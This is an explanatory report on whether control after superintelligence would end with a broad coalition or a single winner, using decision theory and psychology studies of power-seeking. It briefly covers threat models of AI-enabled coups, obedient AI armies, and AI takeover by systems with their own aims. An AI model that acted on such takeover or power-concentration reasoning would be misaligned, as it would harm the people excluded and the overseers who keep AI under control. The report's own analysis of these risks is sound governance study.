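# Broad coalitions or a single winner in a contest for control after superintelligence

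## What the contest is about, and what counts as a stable outcome

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. If it exists and at least some people can direct it, control of the world's resources could rest with a broad coalition, in which many parties with different aims each keep a secure share of power or resources. Control could also fall to a single winner, meaning one person, small group or state that excludes everyone else from it. People who write about AI governance disagree about which outcome is more likely, which would last and which would be better, and they often argue about all three questions at once.

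The disagreement already affects what people think AI companies should do. The essayist Scott Alexander has defended a "plan C", in which the companies that take AI safety seriously widen their lead, pause near the dangerous threshold, make one system as safe as they can, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that in practice this is the same as an openly domineering race to get ahead. He thinks the AI scene around San Francisco has moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking.

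### Why control of AI might bring control of everything else

The worry about a single winner depends on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world against all opposition. No state has ever had one, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives several reasons why AI could provide one.

The contest is partly over control of a loyal force. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and these people can refuse orders or change sides. An army and a bureaucracy made of AI systems that follow every command would remove that check. A company at the technological frontier might build such a force from scratch.

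Growth could also widen an early lead. Under ordinary exponential growth, a party with a head start stays ahead by a constant factor. If growth is faster than exponential, that factor rises. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy example, two economies follow the same curve, with size e^(t²) at time t, but the leader is one unit of time ahead. The leader's economy is then larger by a factor of e^((t+1)² − t²), or e^(2t+1), which is about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2. The example depends on faster-than-exponential growth, which may not happen or may not last long.

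A leader could also turn a temporary lead into a permanent one by claiming resources that nobody uses yet. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so whoever built industry in space first could far outgrow everyone else without attacking anyone.

All these routes assume that the AI obeys someone. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) distinguishes an AI-enabled coup, in which AI seizes power for the small group that controls it, from an AI takeover, in which superhuman AI with its own aims seizes power for itself. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026) gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government, and routes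 that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 percentage points. The figures combine gut estimates with a simple model that itself relies on gut estimates, so they are best read as one informed person's opinion.

Assuming that AI obeys people leaves out a lot. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post about how the rivalry between nuclear-armed states might end, puts the chance of existential catastrophe, mainly through AI takeover, at about 58%. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also study AI that seeks power for itself when they ask whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. This report discusses AI with its own aims later, and until then the contestants are people who use AI as a tool.

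### One authority can have many owners

Bostrom, who introduced the term "singleton", defines it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The term is broader than "dictatorship", though readers often take it to mean that. The agency's powers include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

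A world dictatorship fits this definition, and so does a democratic world republic. A singleton can contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives can decide what it does. A singleton need not be a government. Bostrom imagines a moral code whose followers give preferential treatment to other followers. Once enough people have adopted the code and can monitor one another well enough, holdouts gain by joining. If the code then coordinates behaviour across the world, it is also a singleton.

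A broad coalition can form a singleton, for instance when its members agree on one world authority and each keep a secure say in it. The number of highest authorities, the number of people who share control, and how control arose are three separate matters. Naam (2026) treats them as one in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*. The "Singleton" future has one ultra-powerful AI, made by the most trustworthy people, who also happened to be first to build it. The "Plural" future has many AI models and broad access to them. Neither future covers a single authority that many states set up by treaty.

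The stories in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* cover some of the missing combinations. The last row of the table is a case that the post does not include.

| Outcome | Highest authorities | Who shares control | How control arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state secretly builds superintelligence and dictates terms | One | The leadership of the winning project | A decisive lead |
| The nuclear powers build one superintelligence together | One | The governments of those states | Agreement |
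| A lone winner gives up its power and levels the field | One or several, depending on what the winner sets up | Nearly everyone | A decisive lead, then a gift |
| Rivals stay level until they sign a treaty that AI systems enforce | Several, under binding rules | The governments of the rivals | A balance of power, then agreement |
| Two dictators divide the world | Two | Two people | Agreement or stalemate |

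The post classifies the joint project as "multipolar" because no single nation has a decisive advantage there, but by Bostrom's definition the project is a singleton. Even the treaty between rivals might count as one, if its enforcement is strong enough to work like the self-enforcing code. Conversely, the example of the dictators shows that a world can have more than one highest authority and still leave almost everybody out.

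### Gambles, bargains and equilibria

Claims about who would share and who would fight use a few ideas from decision theory and game theory. Expected utility is the standard way to compare a sure thing with a gamble. It is the average of how much a party values each possible outcome, weighted by the outcome's probability. The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails, and no party has reason to accept a deal worth less to it than that.

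A worked example in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) shows both. Two great powers each hold 10 units of resources. Without a deal, each has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage and ending up with 10,000 units, and a 50% chance of losing and ending up with 1 unit. With a deal, each gets 5,000 units for certain. Each power cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, so its utility is their base-10 logarithm. Without a deal, its expected utility is ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, the same as from 100 units for certain. With a deal, its utility is about 3.7.

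The gamble is the disagreement point here, so either power would accept any guaranteed share above 100 units, one percent of the prize, rather than gamble. A power that valued every unit equally would have no reason to sign the deal, because the gamble yields 5,000.5 units on average, slightly more than the deal does.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, such that no party can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose the powers in the example have signed the deal, and each can now keep it or break it. If only one breaks it, that power takes all 10,000 units and leaves the other with 1. If both break it, they are back at the gamble. When the other power keeps the deal, keeping it is worth 3.7 and breaking it is worth 4. When the other power breaks the deal, keeping it is worth 0 and breaking it is worth 2. Each power therefore does better by breaking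 the deal, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is that both break it, which leaves both worse off than if both had kept it.

If swift retaliation leaves a lone cheat with only 100 units, mutual good faith becomes an equilibrium, since 3.7 is greater than 2. Mutual cheating also remains an equilibrium, so the deal can hold but is not guaranteed to.

This test considers only parties that act alone. In a coalition of many members, two or three might gain by leaving together even though none would gain by leaving alone. An agreement is self-enforcing only if no member gains by breaking it and no group of members able to break it gains by doing so.

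### Three meanings of "stable"

When someone calls a shared outcome stable, they may be answering any of these questions:

- Would the parties agree to share before anyone knows who will win?
- Would the leader keep the agreement after pulling ahead?
- Would a shared order, once it is running, resist later attempts to seize control?

In Forethought's example, both powers would agree because they face the same even gamble. Their agreement is weak evidence of how the leader will act later. Forethought also points out that a party has a strong selfish reason to defect once it becomes confident that it could take most of the resources by doing so. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because the leader would have gained by binding itself earlier but had no way to do so.

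A shared order can also arise without any agreement, as when the lone winner in the table gives its power away. The only question left is then whether someone could seize control later, and that threat may come from inside a member state. Davidson and colleagues suggest that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in whichever country leads in AI and expand from there. Even if every government that signed a treaty resisted the temptation to break it, the treaty could still collapse if a faction captured one of those governments.

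Bostrom's remark that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" concerns this last kind of stability. He has in mind surveillance, mind control and other security technologies that stop internal challenges before they emerge. His reasoning applies to democracies as much as to dictatorships. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that a world government's constitution could last for an extremely long time, with no competing states and with AI to entrench it.

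Whether an outcome would last is also a separate question from whether it would be good. Bostrom holds that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. One attraction is that a singleton can solve problems of global coordination, such as arms races. The danger is that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to overtake it, take in its emigrants or offer its people a better example, as other states can when one goes wrong today. Durability therefore increases both the benefits of a good order and the harm of a bad one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also separate the two questions. They think several superintelligences would be safer than one, but they tell readers who disagree to reverse the recommendations, because the model of which outcome is more likely stays the same.

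### The two arguments

The case for expecting stable sharing starts from abundance. Eric Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, compares a world of fixed resources, where one side's gain is the other's loss, with a world where resources grow a thousandfold. Seen from where the parties stand today, the difference between getting 50% and getting 90% of the larger total looks small, and a fight over it could cost them everything. Spelled out, the argument runs:

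1. With superintelligence, a secure share of the world's resources will provide nearly everything that most people want from life.
2. Most people have satiable preferences, which a limited amount of resources or power satisfies or nearly satisfies, so they would rather be sure of a good life than gamble for total control.
3. The people who decide what the main parties do resemble most people in this respect.
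4. Parties that prefer a secure share will join a broad coalition and defend it, and together they are strong enough to stop anyone who does not.
5. So a broad coalition is stable.

Drexler concedes that the value some people place on power over others "remains problematic". The other argument is about those people, the control-seekers. A control-seeker wants to hold total control itself and values a secure share far less, whether its motives are selfish, ideological or moral.

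1. Only one party can have total control, so each control-seeker's aim rules out every other's.
2. Anyone who allies with a control-seeker can therefore expect betrayal as soon as betrayal pays.
3. So control-seekers cooperate poorly, with one another and with everybody else.

People draw two different conclusions from the premise that control-seekers cooperate poorly. Some add that winning takes willing allies, and conclude that control-seekers will lose to a coalition of everyone else. NonZeroSumJames, in *THE NATURAL ALLIANCE OF EVERYONE ELSE*, illustrates this with the plots of heroic fiction, where the villain who plays for ultimate power "can trust no one" and the hero wins because a friend turns up at the right moment. Others add that the parties with a real chance of taking control are mostly control-seekers, and conclude that no coalition among these rivals will hold and that the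 contest will end with a single winner. The hopeful conclusion depends on there being plenty of capable parties who do not want total control, and the bleak one depends on such parties being few or weak.

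## Whether most people would prefer a good life to total control

The case for stable sharing assumes that most people would not risk a secure share for a chance of owning everything. How much risk a person would accept depends on how much they value further gains as their share grows, and can be worked out with a short calculation.

### The odds at which a party would gamble

Let x stand for a party's share of the world's resources, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), and let u(x) stand for how much the party values that share. The party can take a share s for certain, which is worth u(s). Or it can gamble, winning everything with probability p and otherwise ending with nothing. The gamble is worth p × u(1) + (1 − p) × u(0) on average. The two options are equally good when p equals

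p* = [u(s) − u(0)] / [u(1) − u(0)].

This is the indifference probability, p*. A party takes the sure share if its chance of winning is below p* and gambles if its chance is above p*.

Satiable preferences give a curve that climbs and then runs flat, or nearly flat. Diminishing preferences give a curve that goes on climbing, but more and more slowly. Insatiable preferences give a straight line, or something close to one. A curve can also bend upwards, so that each further unit is worth more than the last, and at the extreme nothing short of total control has any value. For a guaranteed fifth of everything (s = 0.2), the results are:

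| Preferences | Utility curve | Indifference probability p* |
|---|---|---|
| Satiable | Flat from one fifth or earlier | 1 |
| Diminishing, logarithmic | log x, where a loser keeps one ten-thousandth | about 0.83 |
| Diminishing, square root | √x | about 0.45 |
| Insatiable | x | 0.2 |
| Increasing | x² | 0.04 |
| Only total control counts | 0 for any share below 1 | 0 |

Forethought's example of the two great powers uses a logarithmic curve. The loser in that example has to keep something, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If the loser kept nothing, only certainty of winning would justify the gamble.

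A party with insatiable preferences won't necessarily fight. If five equally strong parties each have a 20% chance of winning and an offer of 20% of the resources, a party with linear utility is indifferent between fighting and sharing, and any damage from the fight would make it prefer to share. It gambles only when its chance of winning exceeds the share it is offered. The control-seekers, at the bottom of the table, would gamble on slim odds.

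The formula also assumes that losers get nothing. If the winner leaves each loser a twentieth of everything, p* for the square-root party drops from 0.45 to about 0.29. A fully satiated party that would be just as comfortable under the winner has no reason to prefer sharing. So part of the preference for a secure share comes from fear of what a winner would do, and a contender who could credibly promise to treat the losers well would weaken that preference.

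Any share also carries some risk. Suppose the arrangement lasts with probability q, and the party ends with nothing if it collapses. The chance of winning at which the party is indifferent between gambling and sharing then falls from p* to q × p*. Even a satiated party, with p* = 1, does better by gambling if its chance of winning is higher than the chance that the deal will hold. For example, someone who wants only a quiet life would do better to fight if they thought the peace had a 60% chance of lasting and their own side had a 70% chance of winning.

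### Resources, rule and freedom from rule

People might want a share of resources from the contest, but they might also want to rule others or to have nobody rule them. Growth can give everyone more resources, and everyone can be free of a master at the same time whether the world is rich or poor. But if one person rules the world, nobody else can, however much the economy grows. The argument for sharing therefore holds only if most people want freedom, or resources up to a point, and care little about ruling.

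The claim that most people would prefer a good life to total control also depends on their not being too altruistic in a particular way. Suppose someone believes that each galaxy full of happy people is as valuable as the last, and that the other contenders would waste theirs. That person's utility is linear in the number of galaxies they control, so p* = s. The same is true of a tyrant who wants a shrine to himself in every galaxy. Given a choice between a fifth of the universe and a 30% chance of winning all of it, both would gamble. The altruist may have scruples about seizing power that the tyrant lacks, but those are separate from the preference over outcomes. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) gives a reason why a thoughtful altruist might not be satisfied with a merely pleasant world. Most people asked to picture utopia would describe a society like ours without its worst flaws, but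 that improvement on the present might be very small compared with the further improvement from there to the best future humanity could achieve.

Most people are partly selfish and partly altruistic, and economic growth can change which motive guides their spending. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the usual argument that spending on selfish wants brings diminishing returns quickly, while spending on altruistic ones does so slowly or not at all. A poor person spends almost everything on themselves, but once rich enough, they would spend almost all additional wealth on others, even if their altruism is weak.

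A toy calculation shows how this affects willingness to gamble. Suppose a woman values x units spent on herself at ln(x), and each unit spent on others at 0.001. After spending 1,000 units on herself, she gains more by spending the rest on others. She can accept a guaranteed fifth of the world or gamble for all of it, and losing would leave her with one unit. If the world holds 1,000 units, p*, the chance of winning at which she is indifferent between the two, is ln(200)/ln(1,000), or about 0.77. If the world holds a million units, p* falls to about 0.20, because nearly all the value at stake comes from spending on others, where each extra unit is worth the same to her. This is awkward for the argument from abundance, since she is much more willing to gamble in the richer world.

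It is unclear how many people are like her. Forethought puts the total wealth of the world's billionaires at about $16 trillion, which at a 5% return would yield $800 billion a year without touching the principal. They give away around $50 billion, or 6% of that. On the whole, then, billionaires have not shown a strong desire to use their wealth altruistically, though they have not shown that they are content with what they have either. Forethought lists selfish wants that could stay linear, such as twice as many years of bliss, twice as many blissful copies of oneself, or galaxies kept as collector's items.

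### How much money people want

The largest direct test of whether people's wants are limited is Bain and Bongiorno (2022), *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*. The two psychologists asked 7,860 people in 42 community samples across six continents how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life". People tend to think about the long hours, risks or crimes that a fortune would take, so the researchers asked them to choose a prize in an imaginary lottery and told them that their chance of winning was the same whichever prize they chose (Bain, 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*). The prizes started at $10,000 and rose by factors of ten to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

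A bigger prize cost nothing extra, so anyone with unlimited wants should have chosen the biggest. *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, an article from CUSP, a British research centre on sustainable prosperity, reports that under a quarter of people overall did. The share ranged from 8% to 39% across countries. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less.

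Paying $10 million to each of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion. All the wealth in the world today is in the hundreds of trillions of dollars, but the thousandfold growth that Drexler imagines would cover the payments. Judging by these answers, a broad coalition could afford to satisfy most people.

We can learn less from the survey about the minority who chose $100 billion. Their choice shows only that their utility is still rising at that point. People with square-root utility and people with linear utility would both choose it, though they would respond quite differently to a gamble. If the answers are sincere, the 8% to 39% is therefore an upper limit on the proportion whose wants for money are insatiable, and the true figure could be much lower. This group does have something in common with control-seekers, however. Bain and Bongiorno found that they tended to be younger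 city-dwellers who valued power, success and independence, and that they were more common in countries where people accept large differences in power. Indonesia, at almost 40%, fits that pattern, but China doesn't, because few people there had unlimited wants, according to Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* People who chose the top prize were also more likely to say they would use the money to help others, yet they ranked helping others no higher among their values than anyone else did.

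Other research suggests the same about most people. In *Do people believe that you can have too much money?*, Haesevoets, Dierckx and Van Hiel (2022) asked 1,504 people across five studies to imagine winning larger and larger jackpots. On average, the happiness they expected rose at first and then fell as the jackpots grew.

In response to Bain and Bongiorno, economists argued that new wants replace satisfied ones, citing work by Richard Easterlin and colleagues that used a large American study from 1975 to 1991. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno reanalyzed the study's data, which cover 11,865 people, and argued that the earlier conclusion depended on highly selective subsets of the data.

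Imaginary lotteries can show that many people's idea of a good life does not require unlimited money, but not what those people would do in a real contest. Participants in the studies lost no money by answering modestly, and some may have done so to look modest or because they feared the envy and begging letters that a huge win brings today. They were also judging how much money an ideal life would take based on what money can buy now, which does not include an extra thousand years of health. Most importantly, no rival was about to take whatever they did not claim. The people who run states and AI companies may also want power more than the public does, so even a perfect survey of the public would be an imperfect guide to the contenders.

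### Power over others and power over oneself

Studies of why people seek power are more relevant here than studies of money, which is a poor proxy for control. In *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?*, Lammers, Stoker and colleagues (2016) distinguished between influence over other people and autonomy, meaning freedom from other people's influence. In nine studies in Europe, the United States and India, people who experienced their power as autonomy wanted power more, while experiencing it as influence made no difference. Gaining autonomy, but not influence, also satisfied the desire for power.

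This result strongly supports the case for broad coalitions, because a secure share gives its holder autonomy. If most people seek power for the sake of autonomy, they should stop seeking more power once they have enough autonomy. The Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control* describes a similar finding by M. Ena Inesi of London Business School and her colleagues, that people who lack power clamour for choice and people who have plenty of choice strive less for power.

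Economists have tried to measure the same want. In 2014 Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz ran an experiment in which participants could keep a decision or hand it to somebody else, and stated the minimum effort they would require from that person before handing it over. Each participant's answers identified pairs of gambles, one with control and one without, that the participant treated as equally good. Later the participants valued the same gambles with no decision attached. Comparing the two showed that most participants had been willing to accept a worse gamble to decide for themselves.

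People may pay because they like power, because they dislike depending on others, or because they like relying on themselves. Experiments in France and Japan, reported in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), measured these three motives separately. In both countries, only self-reliance had a significant effect. This differs somewhat from Lammers and colleagues, who found that independence from others mattered most, but the urge to dominate explained little in either case.

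An experiment by the economist Moira Gidseg complicates this picture. In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) gave 193 undergraduates at the University of Arizona a chance to buy power over a partner. Both people in a pair started with $12.30. One of them could spend up to $2 to raise or lower the partner's payment, within a range that widened with the amount spent. The buyer's own payment depended only on how much they spent, and the partner could do nothing in return. So a person who wanted only money or independence had no reason to buy power.

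About three quarters bought power in at least two of the eleven rounds. Gidseg sorted the students by what they did with it:

- 28% were benevolent: they raised their partner's payment at least once and never lowered it.
- 37% were capricious: they raised it in some rounds and lowered it in others.
- 10% were malevolent: they lowered it at least once and never raised it.
- 24% were selfish: they bought power once or not at all.

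Many of the buyers seem to have liked the power itself. They often paid for a wider range than they used. In a second version of the game, with power only over worthless points, many spent just as much as they had when real money was involved. It made no difference whether the partner would learn who had the power, so Gidseg concludes that the attraction was discretion, the range of things one could do to another person. Confusion is an unlikely explanation, since every student first had to pass a quiz on the rules and the unused purchases did not decline in later rounds.

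The results are compatible with those of Lammers and colleagues if people usually seek high positions for autonomy but also have an underlying taste for discretion over others. A student who pays a dollar or two to adjust a stranger's earnings has not shown that this taste is strong enough to stake a good life on a bid to control the world. But the students bought more power when it was cheaper. If obedient AI let people rule others with almost no sacrifice, more people might try it, including people who would never have fought for the chance.

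### A model with mostly easygoing people

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers what happens if most people have satiable wants but share power with a few who do not. The essay sorts powerholders into types and asks how many people should hold power if the aim is a near-best future, assuming that value increases linearly with resources on the correct moral view.

Easygoers value additional resources less the more they have. They might want the Milky Way to be a pleasant human utopia and care little about the rest of the universe. Bodhisattvas (the name comes from Buddhism) want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse flourishing societies, which is the correct aim in the model. Rivals also want as many resources as they can get, but for something incompatible with that aim, such as copies of themselves or pristine, empty space.

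After an intelligence explosion, the powerholders buy space resources at auction. The easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and nearby galaxies but leave distant ones cheap. Bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant galaxies, so the future achieves a fraction B/(B + R) of its possible value, where B and R are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals. If there are no bodhisattvas or rivals, the future achieves almost no value by this standard.

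Forethought's illustration assumes that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. With 100 powerholders, the expected value is about 1% of the maximum, because the group probably contains neither type. With 10,000 it is about 43%, and with 100,000 it is almost 50%, which is the bodhisattvas' expected share of the contested resources. Adding more people after that does not change the expected value. The true rates are unknown. Forethought multiplies rough ranges for strong commitment to doing good (0.1% to 50% of people), a good way of reflecting (10% to 50% of those) and the right starting intuitions (1% to 100% of those), and gets a range from one bodhisattva in four people to one in a million. If rivals are about as rare as bodhisattvas, adding powerholders keeps raising the expected value until there are somewhere between 100,000 and a million of them.

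The fourth type, destroyers, would wreck the whole future if they could, for instance by setting off an unstoppable physical chain reaction. A single destroyer reduces the future's value to zero. If one in a million powerholders is a destroyer, a group of 10,000 has a 1% chance of including one, and a group of a million has a 63% chance. Forethought guesses that the rate is between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million, in which case adding powerholders helps only up to about 10,000. It also thinks it rather unlikely that one actor could do so much damage alone.

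Forethought combines this with gains from argument and trade, and estimates that the optimum is 10,000 to a million powerholders. It suspects that the real optimum is higher because the model leaves out fairness and the bad character of people who stage coups. The estimate is also based on the assumption that powerholders differ from one another as much as two random people do. Members of a clique that seized power together would be far more alike, so the clique would be less diverse than its size suggests.

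The model is about how good a shared future would be, and it assumes that the auction's results will hold. Peaceful division in the model also depends on rivals being rare. Forethought says that if more than a tenth of powerholders are rivals, a few highly motivated bodhisattvas add little. Up to a quarter of the people in the lottery survey wanted the largest fortune on offer. Most of them are probably not rivals in Forethought's sense, since wanting $100 billion is very different from wanting every galaxy, but one in four is so far above one in 10,000 that the assumption could easily be wrong.

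### Wants that grow and wants that clash

Even if most people are easygoers now, they may not stay that way. Forethought concedes that people could develop wants that take more resources to satisfy after long reflection, after satisfying all their present wants, or once technology lets one person enjoy a galaxy's worth of resources. It replies that many people would not care to act on the conclusions of such reflection. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of buying your partner a birthday present even though you suspect that, after countless years of ethical thought, you would no longer see why your partner's interests should come before a stranger's. Forethought also replies that if people settle how to divide the world before their wants change, the division will reflect the wants they have today.

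Timing helps less if resources can change hands afterwards. Forethought points out that patient people save more, and that some of them may choose to have more children. Over a long enough period, wealth would shift towards those who always want more for the future, even if nobody fought or cheated. A coalition of contented people could be otherwise stable and still end up with a few insatiable members owning most of its wealth.

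Status is a different problem because it is relative. Suppose two parties each care only about how far ahead of the other they are. If one has a share x of the world's resources and the other has the rest, the first party's lead is x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1, which rises linearly with x. Multiplying the world's resources by a thousand doesn't change this, so abundance doesn't make these parties more willing to share. But people can compete for status in many fields, and the best chess player need not envy the best cook. The lottery answers are also somewhat reassuring, because anyone who asked for $10 million when they could have asked for $100 billion was content to leave many people richer than themselves.

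People may also want worlds that cannot coexist. Today they agree on the value of many things, such as health and wealth, but Forethought argues that much of this agreement is about means. For example, someone who thinks a good life consists of maximum pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of fulfilled wishes both want hospitals. With enough technology, the first might aim for an undifferentiated state of bliss with hardly any wishes, which the second would see as a disaster.

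Forethought's main answer is trade. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority want to create as much happiness as possible, the majority can have the Milky Way and the minority can have every other galaxy within reach. Each side gets nearly everything it hoped for. Even when everyone's goals take a lot of resources, people can agree to contribute to a common good that each of them values a little. Suppose each person values a unit spent on their own project at 1 and a unit spent on the common good at m. If N people each move one unit to the common good, each gives up 1 and gains N × m, so everyone at least breaks even once N reaches 1/m. If m is one thousandth, that takes a thousand people. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* concludes that the gains from trade grow with the number of people who share power.

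These deals work for people who want something in their own territory. They do much less for someone who wants a practice stopped everywhere or all of space left empty. Only control over how others use their shares would satisfy such a person.

### Whether contented people would resist a seizure

The coalition must also defend itself, and it may be worse at this if its members' wants can be fully satisfied. Suppose one party claims every galaxy beyond the Milky Way. An easygoer with a secure home has lost nothing they cared about, but would have to give something up to resist. The studies in which autonomy satisfied the desire for power are therefore also a reason for concern, because people who stop seeking power once they are comfortable may also stop guarding it.

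Farsighted easygoers would see that whoever owns the rest of the universe can later take the Milky Way as well, so anyone who dreads having a master should object while objecting still works. There is some evidence that ordinary people care a lot about not having one. In *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023) asked people in Brazil, France and the United States to choose between pairs of imaginary societies that differed in features such as income, inequality and free elections. They surveyed 2,000 people in each country, according to the website Big Think. People's incomes would have to triple before they accepted the loss of free elections, according to the University of Barcelona's *Citizens would only give up free elections*. Adserà and colleagues found an authoritarian minority in all three countries,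 but thought it very unlikely that offers of more income or other goods could turn a majority against democracy.

Tripling everyone's income would be expensive in today's economy, but in an economy a thousand times larger, a would-be ruler could triple everyone's present income with 0.3% of total output. That offer might well be tempting if people still live on something like today's incomes while one party owns the new wealth. If the new wealth is already spread evenly, nobody can triple the incomes people have by then, because total output is not large enough. People whose wants are satiable would also have little use for the extra money.

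## Whether people who seek control cooperate poorly

A coalition of contented people might survive despite guarding itself badly if the people who want to overthrow it can't work together. Optimists expect such a coalition to survive because they think people who seek control cooperate poorly. Pessimists use the same premise to predict that no coalition among the leading contenders will hold.

Neither conclusion follows from the premise alone. The optimists also assume that winning takes willing allies, which may stop being true once obedient AI can replace them. For the optimists to be right, everyone else must also recognise a control-seeker in time. They must also cooperate better with one another than the control-seeker does with followers, because a poor cooperator can still beat opponents who cooperate worse.

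The pessimists have to assume that most of the strong contenders seek control, and they also have to explain why the rivalry would end with one winner. Distrust alone doesn't explain this, because two control-seekers who distrust each other might stay deadlocked for decades.

Both conclusions could be right in different situations. A would-be dictator inside a democracy needs support from officials, soldiers and voters, and may fail for lack of it. In a contest among the two or three states with the strongest AI, there may be no outsider strong enough to change the outcome.

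### Allies who want the same thing

No division of the world can satisfy two people who each value only total control, but they may still need each other's help against a third contender.

Take three equally strong control-seekers, A, B and C. If all three fight separately, each has one chance in three of winning. A and B could instead join forces, beat C, and then fight each other. If both commit everything, they are certain to beat C, and each then has an even chance in the last fight. But either ally can hold troops back for that fight. Say that C loses 80% of the time if one ally holds back and 50% of the time if both do, and that an ally who alone held back wins the last fight 70% of the time. The chances of ending up in control are then:

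| | B commits everything | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A commits everything | A 50%, B 50% | A 24%, B 56% |
| A holds back | A 56%, B 24% | A 25%, B 25% |

Each ally does better by holding back, whatever the other does. When both hold back, each has a 25% chance of winning, down from 33% before the alliance. If they foresee this, they won't form the alliance.

The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates what control-seekers need in order to cooperate. If A and B could inspect each other's forces and punish shirking, their alliance would raise each one's chance of winning from 33% to 50%. It would still end when C was beaten, because A and B would then be each other's only remaining rivals. Someone with satiable preferences has less reason to turn on an ally at that point, but might still strike first if they suspected that the ally was a control-seeker.

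This argument is about incentives, not character, so it applies even to a kind and scrupulous altruist whose plan for the universe leaves no room for anyone else's, unless scruples override the plan. A separate argument is that people who want power tend to be selfish, deceitful or quarrelsome, and so cooperate badly even when cooperation would serve them. The two arguments can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person. A rich enough coalition can buy off someone greedy and aggressive whose wants have a limit, but not someone courteous who will accept nothing less than their whole plan.

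The argument from incentives also applies only to rivals for the top position, which most of a control-seeker's allies don't want. They want money, land or safety, which a ruler can provide without giving up control. Their main worry is whether the ruler will still provide these things after winning.

### Personality and cooperation in economic games

Psychologists have tested the argument from personality in games played for small or imaginary sums of money. In the public goods game, for example, each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally among the members, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each member does best by contributing nothing. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) combined 770 studies of six such games and calculated how strongly 51 traits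 correlated with cooperative or generous play. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Trait | Correlation with cooperative or generous play |
|---|---|
| Desire for power and for coming out on top | −0.09 |
| Preference for hierarchy between social groups | −0.12 |
| Competitiveness | −0.12 |
| Greed, meaning an insatiable desire for more | −0.16 |
| Machiavellianism (cynical, self-interested duplicity) | −0.16 |
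| Psychopathy | −0.16 |
| Honesty-humility | 0.20 |
| Weight placed on other people's outcomes | 0.26 |

The correlations have the signs the argument predicts, but the effects are small. If half of all people cooperate, a correlation of −0.09 means that about 45% of the more power-hungry half cooperate, compared with 55% of the other half. People who seek control are presumably much more extreme than the average volunteer, but if the trend continues in a straight line, a person greedier than 999 people in 1,000 would be less cooperative than only about two thirds of people.

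Machiavellian players behaved almost exactly like everyone else (a correlation of −0.02) when they had to accept or reject another player's offer and had no way to exploit anyone. Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy were also less strongly linked to uncooperative behavior in games with real money than in imaginary ones, so people with these traits may cooperate more in practice than their choices in imaginary games suggest.

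Less comfortingly, competitive and Machiavellian people differed more from other players in games where interests conflicted only mildly than in games where the conflict was sharp. Drexler hopes that abundance will make conflicts of interest milder, but such people seem to differ most from others under those conditions. However, the comparison includes few studies of Machiavellianism.

### Leaders who fear for their position

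Jon Maner and Nicole Mead looked more directly at people who like to be in charge, in experiments published in 2010. *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016) describes these experiments in detail. Maner and Mead used questionnaires to measure two motives. People high in dominance motivation agreed with statements such as "I would enjoy having authority over people", while those high in prestige motivation wanted others to admire them and ask for their advice.

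The researchers then put some participants in charge of small groups. They told some of these leaders that their position was safe and others that roles might change depending on how everyone performed. A third set of participants belonged to groups of equals. The experimenter also mentioned in passing that one member of the group was especially good at the task.

Insecure leaders with a strong dominance motive treated a skilled group member as a threat. In a puzzle-building task, they made that person the timekeeper. When they had to exclude someone, they chose the skilled member and kept an inept one. In another experiment, they withheld most of the best clues, which the group needed. Leaders who mainly wanted prestige did none of this.

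In later experiments by the same laboratory, insecure, dominance-motivated leaders also kept skilled subordinates from talking to other members, which would have made it harder to form an alliance against the leader. When they arranged the seating, they sat about 5 inches from a skilled subordinate, apparently to keep watch, compared with about 25 inches in a group of equals.

The bad behaviour disappeared when the leader's position was safe, when everyone had equal authority, and when the group was competing against another group. A race in which the lead keeps changing hands resembles the condition where the leader's position was insecure, so people who seek control should behave badly in it. An order that gave every member a secure share would be more like the group of equals, where even people with a strong dominance motive shared information freely. But the people in that group had no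 top position to win, whereas people in a contest for the world would.

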